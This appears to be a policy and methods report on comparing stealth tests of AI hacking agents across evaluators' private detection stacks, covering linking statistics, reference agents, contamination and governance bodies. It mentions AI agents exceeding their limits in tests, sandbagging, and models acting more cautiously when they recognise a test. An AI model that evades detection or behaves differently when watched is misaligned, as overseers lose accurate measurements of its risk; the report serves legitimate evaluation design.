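| Reference agent | 16 of 40 detected (40%) | 28 of 40 detected (70%) |
| New model | 20 of 40 detected (50%) | Not tested |

The reference agent's odds of detection are 0.67 (0.4/0.6) at A and 2.33 (0.7/0.3) at B, which is 3.5 times as high. The new model's odds at A are 1, so the formula predicts odds of 3.5 at B, or a detection rate of 78%.

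All three counts contribute to the uncertainty of this prediction. The variance of a log-odds estimate from *n* runs is about 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)), and the three variances add up:

standard error = √[1/(40 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 1/(40 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 1/(40 × 0.5 × 0.5)] ≈ 0.57

The predicted log-odds are ln 3.5, or 1.25. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.57, then converting back to probabilities, gives a 95% range of about 53% to 91%.

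If B had tested the new model itself and detected it in 31 of 40 runs, the interval would have been narrower, about 62% to 88%. Linking is therefore mainly useful when a direct test is impossible, such as when a developer has given only one institute early access. Evaluators can reuse the reference runs for every later model, so it is worth making many of them. With 400 reference runs per stack, the predicted range would shrink to between 64% and 87%.

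Linking can also reverse a ranking. Suppose B tests a different new model and detects it in 24 of 40 runs, or 60%. That is higher than the 50% A found for its own new model, but dividing the odds of detection by 3.5 gives a predicted rate of 30% at A, which makes B's model the stealthier of the two. The evidence is weak, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five if the two models were equally stealthy.

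If evaluators also publish how many runs were undetected successes, readers can apply the same kind of formula to the undetected success rate.

### When stacks differ in kind

Suppose B later gets access to the new model and detects it in 14 of 40 runs, or 35%. The formula predicts an observed rate between about 48% and 93%, allowing for chance in those 40 runs. If the agents and stacks haven't changed since, 35% is strong evidence that the stacks differ in what they detect and not only in how strict they are. For example, B might watch individual machines closely and the network hardly at all. It would then often catch a reference agent that leaves most of its traces on machines, but miss a new model that leaves them mainly in network records.

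Runs with a single reference agent can't reveal this in advance. For *k* agents tested on all of *m* stacks, the number of independent checks on the formula is the number of detection rates minus the number of unknowns:

km − (k + m − 1) = (k − 1)(m − 1)

The formula has one unknown for each agent and one for each stack, minus one because only differences matter, so the reference agent's stealth can be set to zero. With one agent, the formula fits any results perfectly, so they provide no check on it. Testing the new model at A adds one rate but also one unknown, the model's stealth, so it adds no check either.

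Several reference agents with different habits can provide a check before anyone tests the new model. In another invented example, with 40 runs per cell:

| Reference agent | Where it leaves most traces | Stack A | Stack B | Odds at B ÷ odds at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine logs | 40% | 70% | 3.5 |
| 2 | Sign-in records | 55% | 80% | 3.3 |
| 3 | Network records | 60% | 30% | 0.3 |

B is stricter against agents 1 and 2, but A is stricter against agent 3, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The new model's predicted detection rate at B is 78%, 77% or 22%, depending on which of the three agents it resembles. The evaluators would therefore know not to publish a single predicted rate.

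Passing such a check is weaker evidence than failing it. With 40 runs per cell, the true ratios in the last column must differ by a factor of about 6.5 for evaluators to have an 80% chance of noticing that two agents disagree. A smaller difference could go unnoticed and still make a prediction inaccurate.

The same problem arises when researchers combine ordinary AI benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces a model's results on many benchmarks to one number. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score nearly perfectly on abstract reasoning puzzles and close to chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single number can't represent both patterns, so the analysis uses four numbers.

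*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests for such differences by fitting two versions of a formula like the one above, one with a single underlying trait for each model and one with a separate trait for each of two benchmarks. Stealth evaluators could likewise compare a version that gives each agent one stealth value with a version that gives it a separate value for each kind of stack. The version with more values will always fit existing runs at least as well, so the fair test is which version better predicts new runs.

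An evaluator that used AI judges in place of sensors would be an extreme case. Dawson and Wood found that their judges agreed about how agents handled passwords and keys but disagreed about how much noise was acceptable, and noise is closer to what a sensor would respond to.

### Scripts or AI agents as the reference?

Medical laboratories have learned that a convenient reference sample can give misleading results if it is not commutable. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that a commutable reference must produce the same response as a routine sample with the same content, whichever method a laboratory uses. A sample may be commutable for some pairs of methods but not for others.

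*Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared control samples on five instruments. A commercial control behaved like patients' blood on only two to four of the five, depending on its glucose concentration. Whole blood prepared by the researchers behaved like patients' blood on all five.

Like the commercial control, a scripted attack is cheap and stable, and no AI company can withdraw it. But a script doesn't change course when a command fails, as an AI agent does, so two stacks that are equally strict against the script may differ in strictness against an agent. Evaluators also have to edit the script to fit each network, and after enough edits they are no longer running the same reference.

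Scripts also tend to give all-or-nothing results. If evaluators run the same commands against a stack 40 times, it will usually raise an alert every time or never, and the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite. Evaluators could instead run 40 different scripts and count how many each stack detects.

An AI reference agent varies its actions naturally, but evaluators may not all be running the same agent. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by Epoch AI, which found that the choice of company serving a model caused the widest swings in its benchmark results. Evaluators can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights and each running an exact copy on their own hardware, with the same scaffold and settings.

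Using both scripts and AI agents as references is probably best. Medical schemes may need samples for several hundred laboratories, as *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers* explains, so they mostly send processed material. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* describes a compromise in which organisers occasionally include natural human serum alongside the regular processed samples. Stealth evaluators could run scripts every month to catch changes in a stack, and AI reference agents less often to check that the scripts still give a fair comparison.

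### Ageing, contamination and models that recognise a test

A fixed reference agent becomes less informative as defences improve. Suppose A now detects it in 38 of 40 runs and B in 39. The odds of detection at B are about twice those at A, but the 95% range for that ratio runs from roughly 0.2 to 24, so evaluators can no longer tell which stack is stricter. They would need to introduce a newer agent before this happens and run both agents for a while.

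*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) addresses a similar problem, linking benchmark scores across generations of AI models. It uses ten anchor benchmarks that cover both old and new models and still separate the recent ones. To test for contamination, it recalculates the scale with a different set of anchors. Stealth evaluators with several reference agents could leave out one agent at a time and check whether any stack's estimated strictness changes much.

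Contamination of a reference agent would come mainly from defenders. If evaluators run the same agent for years, a security vendor may write a rule that recognises it and little else. Suppose such a rule raises B's detection rate for the reference agent from 70% to 90%. B's odds of detection would then appear to be 13.5 times A's, rather than 3.5 times. For a model that B detects in 78% of runs, the predicted detection rate at A would be 21%, when the true rate is 50%. Every model tested at B would look stealthier than it is. To detect such tuning, evaluators could keep a second reference agent private, as they might a second rule set. If only the public agent's detection rate rises sharply, someone has probably tuned the stack to it.

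AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a new model treats A's range as an exercise but takes B's for a real network, it may act more cautiously on B's, and the result will look like a difference between the stacks. Reference runs with a weaker agent that never notices tests would not reveal this problem. If the model recognises both ranges, the link may work perfectly even though neither score reflects how the model would attack a real company. Evaluators could test for this by changing the clues on a single range, such as obviously artificial machine names, and checking whether the detection rate changes.

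### What hierarchical models add

The simple formula assumes that no agent is unusually easy or hard for a particular stack to detect. A hierarchical model can instead estimate how large these deviations usually are. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents UK AISI's framework for this kind of analysis. The framework handles data with several layers, such as repeated attempts at tasks within different subject areas. It also uses partial pooling, which moves an estimate based on only a few runs towards the average of its group.

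In an example from HiBayES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts the model's overall performance midway between its results in the two areas. In a linked stealth test, the same approach would keep an evaluator with thousands of runs from dominating the average across stacks.

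A hierarchical version of the linking formula has one more term:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = strictness − stealth + u

The term *u* varies with each pairing of agent and stack. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is *τ*, so *τ* measures how much the stacks differ in kind. A prediction from one reference agent involves four pairings, which adds 4*τ*² to the variance. If *τ* is 0.5, the range for the new model at B widens from 53–91% to about 27–97%, so a result of 35% is no longer surprising.

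With five reference agents instead of one, the range would be about 39% to 95%. Even an unlimited number would only narrow it to about 43% to 94%, because their runs don't measure how the new model interacts with each stack. Evaluators need several agents and several stacks to estimate *τ* at all. Three agents and two stacks would provide only two independent checks, so the estimate would depend heavily on the analysts' prior assumptions.

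Luettgau and colleagues also provide a way to compare statistical models by how well they are likely to predict new data. Evaluators could use it to decide whether they need the extra term. The framework can estimate the effects of different scaffolds or of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) if there are runs with and without each.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four statistical methods. Hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark for AI agents, but the study notes that evaluators rarely use them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use related methods to separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores and to estimate each item's difficulty. Evaluators could apply both kinds of analysis to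 linked stealth tests using the published counts, without access to anyone's telemetry.

### How educational testers link exam scores

Educational testers can compare students who took different exams if both groups answered some of the same questions, called anchor items. In the simplest model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The linking formula for stealth tests is the same, with the stack as the student, the agent as the question, detection as a correct answer, and the reference agents as the anchor items.

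*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used pre-test questions as anchors to put students who took AI-written exams on the same scale as students whose exams used questions from standardised tests. The method assumes that each student's ability stayed constant during the period. Evaluators would have to assume that each stack's detection ability stays constant between its reference runs and its runs with the new model, which may not hold if a detector updates itself.

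Testers can also link sets of questions through people who answered all of them. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with AI models in place of people. It divides benchmark questions into sets of at least 100, estimates the difficulties in each set separately, and uses the models' results to align the scales. The method adjusts each scale's spread as well as its average. Stacks may need the same adjustment, since one may separate noisy agents from quiet ones more sharply than another. The adjustment requires at least two reference agents and works better with many. Li and colleagues used more than 3,000 models, whereas stealth evaluators might have three to five reference agents.

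Researchers have also linked scores from whole AI benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses each model's average score on a benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. With this method, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight. Two evaluators with nearly identical commercial detectors would distort linked stealth scores in the same way. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a rising curve to each benchmark. Because this forces all the benchmarks to rank the models in the same order, it includes an optional correction for models that do unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks.

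### Has any AI evaluator tried this?

A search found no published test in which AI evaluators ran shared reference agents against private detection stacks, though unpublished attempts may exist. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined each institute's part in the International Network's three joint exercises and found no later published exercise.

The third exercise, in which several institutes ran the same two hacking agents, is the closest precedent, but it had no detection stacks to link. Seah and colleagues say it was meant to help them understand the problems of agent testing, and that the scores mattered less. The two models could be useful reference agents because anyone can download them and they behave differently when stuck, but they may already be too weak to represent current attackers.

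NIST has started a programme that avoids the need for linking. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency tests models on datasets developers can't see, and that outside researchers can contribute data and tasks. If NIST or another body held every evaluator's range and detection stack, it could run each model against all of them. Evaluators with classified rules or restrictive licences might be unable to hand theirs over, in which case they would still need reference runs.

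ISO/IEC recognises that new fields may lack valid methods, suitable items or enough participants for proficiency testing. It suggests alternatives such as a trial round that doesn't judge the participants, or a comparison between two laboratories. For stealth tests, a trial with three reference agents and two stacks would take 240 runs, with 40 runs of each agent on each stack. At $168 a run, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve on Zero Energy, the trial would cost about $40,000, although an older model with downloadable weights would probably cost less.

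## Who could set a common protocol, and who would have to follow it?

Most bodies that could write a common protocol have no power to impose it. A trial of shared reference agents would cost only about $40,000, but someone would have to choose the agents, define which alerts count, and get evaluators in several countries to use the same agents and definition.

### The candidates

| Body | Whom it can bind | Access to models | Independence from developers |
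|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Nobody | Through its members | High, though members answer to governments |
| National institutes | Nobody, in Britain and the US | Early versions with safeguards off, by voluntary agreement | Rely on developers' goodwill |
| Standards bodies | Nobody, until a law or contract cites the standard | None of their own | Companies sit on the committees |
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Legal power to request it | High |
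| Frontier Model Forum | Its members, by consent | Each member has its own models | None |
| A body of independent evaluators | Its members | Whatever each can negotiate | Depends on who pays |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the clearest mandate to set a common protocol, because it exists to improve measurement and already plans guidance on agents. But any protocol would need the support of ten governments, and each could still choose not to follow it.

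National institutes have the most practical experience. CyberScoop describes a collaboration in which companies gave government researchers access to their models, classifiers and training data. UK AISI says that state-backed evaluators can also draw on national security information. An institute that knows how a hostile state's hackers work could build a more realistic detection stack than a private firm, but it would also have more reason to keep it secret.

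AISI gets advanced models under voluntary agreements, as Country News reports, so a company that disliked a protocol could withdraw. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that these were renegotiated versions of deals from the Biden administration, which suggests that the terms can change with the government.

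The United States also has a framework for vetting models before release, but outsiders can't read it. The White House went through it with leading AI companies in August and had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Smaller developers were unhappy about this (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). If the framework covers stealth, independent evaluators can't align their tests with it.

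Standards bodies such as ISO typically take about three years to produce an international standard, and developers release new models every few months. So these bodies are better suited to the parts of a protocol that rarely change, such as the report format, than to rule sets or reference agents.

The Frontier Model Forum can move faster because its members are few and already agree on much. Most of their frameworks set one threshold for models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and another for models that complete an attack without human help. The Forum suggests that companies may also need to agree on what "state of the art" security means, which would be a first step towards a common detection stack. But if the Forum set the protocol, its members would be writing the test for their own models.

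Independent evaluators could instead form their own body, as anti-malware testers did with AMTSO. That body could require members to disclose their methods and funding without waiting for any government, though it couldn't make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

### Commitments already in force

The EU has the strongest legal basis for requiring a common protocol. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model for evaluation.

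The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It asks for three qualities in model evaluations:

- Internal validity means that the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. A stealth score lacks it if a sensor crashed during the runs.
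- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A range without simulated staff may lack it.
- Reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results under the same conditions. This is impossible with a detector that updates itself.

Two companies could meet all three requirements and still publish stealth scores that can't be compared, because the Code doesn't prescribe a range, a rule set or a definition of detection. It names cyber offence as a systemic risk. It also lists evasion of human oversight among the capabilities to consider, but that refers to a model escaping its operators' control rather than an intruder avoiding a company's sensors.

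In the United States, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The outside assessors have to establish whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). In context, "detection" means the company's own detection of problems with its models. An auditor could confirm that all three work without testing whether a hospital or bank would notice an attack by the model.

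*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying it out. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Because these standards are internal to each company, there could be six different sets. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

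The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those meetings would be a natural place to raise stealth testing, but the Accord doesn't cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 anyone can download.

### What became of OpenAI's meeting?

After agents went beyond their limits in tests by AISI and Irregular, OpenAI promised on 4 August to convene national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers "in the coming weeks" on safer practices for high-risk tests. It also said that Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment. By early December, there appeared to be no public record of the meeting or a resulting protocol, though the participants may have met privately. The stated purpose was to run dangerous tests safely, and agreement on that would not have settled how to score detection.

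On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and for national and international standards that complement each other. The next day, OpenAI set out what it wants outside assessors to examine. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), assessors would, among other things, test how agents interact with access controls, sandboxing and detection under realistic conditions. This comes closer to stealth testing than anything in the Accord, but it is part of a review of OpenAI's own safeguards, so it would measure whether an agent can evade its developer's controls.

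In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. None of these evaluations tests whether a defended network would detect an intrusion agent.

On 12 October, UK AISI also published its view of which technical practices AI developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them.

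### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

A developer usually chooses and pays the company that tests its unreleased model, and agrees on the scope of the test with it. This gives the developer some influence even if the evaluator is honest. In the invented panel of three stacks, agent X's undetected success rate ranged from 5% to 50%. A developer that wanted agent X to look safe would hire the evaluator whose stack gave 5%, and every number in the resulting report could still be correct.

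A developer can also take advantage of chance differences between test results. Suppose it commissions five evaluators with equally strict detection stacks, and each runs the agent 20 times. If the agent's true undetected success rate is 30%, the lowest of the five scores will average about 18%. If the developer publishes only that score, readers will think the agent is much easier to catch than it is. A protocol could prevent this by requiring evaluators to register every commissioned test before the first run.

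The Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who can do them, but her criticism fits the published wording. She says, for example, that a firm that helped design the controls shouldn't judge them. A security company that sold a developer its detection software would have the same conflict if it ran the developer's stealth test.

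OpenAI's agreements with the four organisations include rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible, which suggests that the Accord demands little.

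Each developer also negotiates its own terms. OpenAI has published some of its testers' confidentiality and publication terms in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Under its September principles, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. Those terms are reasonable for an unpatched flaw, but a protocol for stealth tests should list the facts that no one may redact, starting with the number of runs and the definition of a qualifying alert. Otherwise, one developer's report might include the undetected runs and another's might not.

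### Secrets that can't cross borders

If a government institute builds detection rules from classified intelligence, only people with the right security clearance can inspect them, and one country's clearance doesn't automatically count in another. Four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and have long-standing arrangements for sharing secrets. The others would need separate agreements, and covering every pair of members would take 45 bilateral agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2).

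A government may also use the same detectors on its own networks. If the institute published how often an agent evades them, a foreign intelligence service would learn whether that agent is worth using, even if the detection rules stayed secret. The institute could avoid this by testing on a detection stack built only for testing, but the results would then reveal less about the networks the government cares most about.

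Police forces face a similar conflict between sharing information and protecting methods. In the Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), INTERPOL calls for common terminology, structured reporting and trusted channels, with protection for sensitive techniques. INTERPOL is writing about real crimes, but the same approach to stealth tests would let institutes exchange counts and definitions widely while restricting their rules to cleared staff.

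### How Europe tests its banks

European financial authorities already oversee tests that resemble stealth tests but use human attackers. In 2018, the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks on banks and other financial institutions. Countries could choose whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires institutions that authorities select to carry out such tests, generally at least once every three years.

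A test goes through several steps:

1. The bank sets up a small control team, the only staff who know about the test. It proposes which critical functions to attack, and the authority has to approve the scope.
2. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack that bank and how, and writes scenarios.
3. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks. The bank's defenders don't know that the attack is a test.
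4. Testers and defenders then go through the attack together, working out what the defenders noticed and what they missed.
5. The bank reports the findings and plans its repairs. The authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements.

DORA and its technical standards also regulate the testers. External testers need professional indemnity insurance and at least five references from earlier work. Their team must include a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. A bank may sometimes use its own staff, but it must use external testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use them. Because the bank chooses and pays the external testers, DORA limits the conflict of interest by having the authority follow the test throughout.

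The attestation allows mutual recognition, meaning that once one authority has attested to a test, another can accept it instead of repeating it. Otherwise, a bank that operates in France and Germany would face two long and risky tests of the same systems. The second authority doesn't need to see the bank's detection rules, because it is accepting that the test was done properly.

AI institutes could agree on minimum experience for evaluators, have a public official approve the scope of each contracted test, and attest that the test followed the protocol. A developer could then show the same attestation in several countries, which would save institutes some of the short time they have before a release.

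The analogy fails because the two tests measure different things. A TIBER-EU test uses attackers to examine a defender, while a stealth test uses a detection stack to examine an attacker. Each bank needs to know about its own weaknesses, so it doesn't matter that no two banks face the same scenarios. Readers of stealth results want to compare agents, so the detection stacks have to match or their results have to be linked.

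Mutual recognition of stealth scores would need reference runs as well as attestations, because an attestation would not show how detection rates on one institute's stack relate to those on another's. Institute A could properly attest that its stack detected a new model in half the runs, and institute B could accept this, but B would be wrong to expect the same rate on its own stack.

Timing also differs, because twelve weeks of active testing every three years suits a bank, whose systems change gradually, but an AI agent can finish an attack within a day, and the next model may make the result out of date within months. European authorities recognise each other's tests under a single EU law. Britain, the United States and the EU share no law on AI testing, so their institutes would have to recognise each other's tests on trust or under a new agreement.

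### One protocol or a common core?

A single mandatory protocol would make results easy to compare. Developers couldn't choose a favorable detection stack, and the risk thresholds in their safety policies could refer to one agreed test. A single protocol might also reduce the burden on companies. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* warns that competing national standards could leave them with a confusing patchwork of evaluation regimes. For a small developer, one published test would be easier to prepare for than several private ones.

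One argument against a compulsory protocol is that nobody yet knows which test to require. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk and researchers have no settled ways to measure it. Cotra is writing about humanity losing control of AI. Whether a network detects an intrusion agent is much easier to observe, so the argument is weaker here, but evaluators still disagree about what to count. Requiring one protocol now would also give every developer the same test to train for.

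The other danger is a shared blind spot. Suppose each stack has a 20% chance of seriously misjudging a new agent. If every evaluator uses the same stack, there is a 20% chance that they are all wrong. With three stacks that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.8% (0.2³). But in 48% of cases, one or two of the three will be wrong and the results may conflict, leaving regulators to decide what to do about nearly half of new agents on disputed evidence. Real stacks share many public rules, so their failures would overlap more than this and the benefit would be smaller.

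The alternative is to fix a common core and let evaluators choose the rest. TIBER-EU does this by setting requirements that every participating country must meet and allowing national additions. For stealth tests, the core could consist of the reporting fields, one definition of a qualifying alert, a public rule set applied to every run, and the same three reference agents. Each evaluator would add its own private stack. Readers could directly compare agents tested under the public rules on the same range, and use the reference runs to judge how far the private results could be linked.

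Under this approach, evaluators might treat the optional parts as the real test and neglect the core, or developers might advertise whichever score flatters them. Requiring evaluators to publish the core results alongside any others, and to list them first, would help. Agreeing beforehand on how the results will be used would also help. UK AISI reports that INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, advises evaluators to be clear about which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. For example, if the decision is whether to release a model, regulators could agree in advance that a high undetected success rate on any one of the stacks calls for further testing.

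The common core is the better choice for now, mainly because evaluators can adopt it without giving up secret detectors or waiting for a treaty. The Network could draft it, and two or three institutes could try it on existing ranges. If it worked, the EU AI Office could accept it as one of the standardised protocols that Article 55 requires, which would make it hard for providers in the EU and American developers that sell there to ignore. The Accord's signatories could also write it into their auditors' contracts. Developers that stay out of the EU and don't sign the Accord could ignore it, though evaluators could still apply the core to any model they can download.
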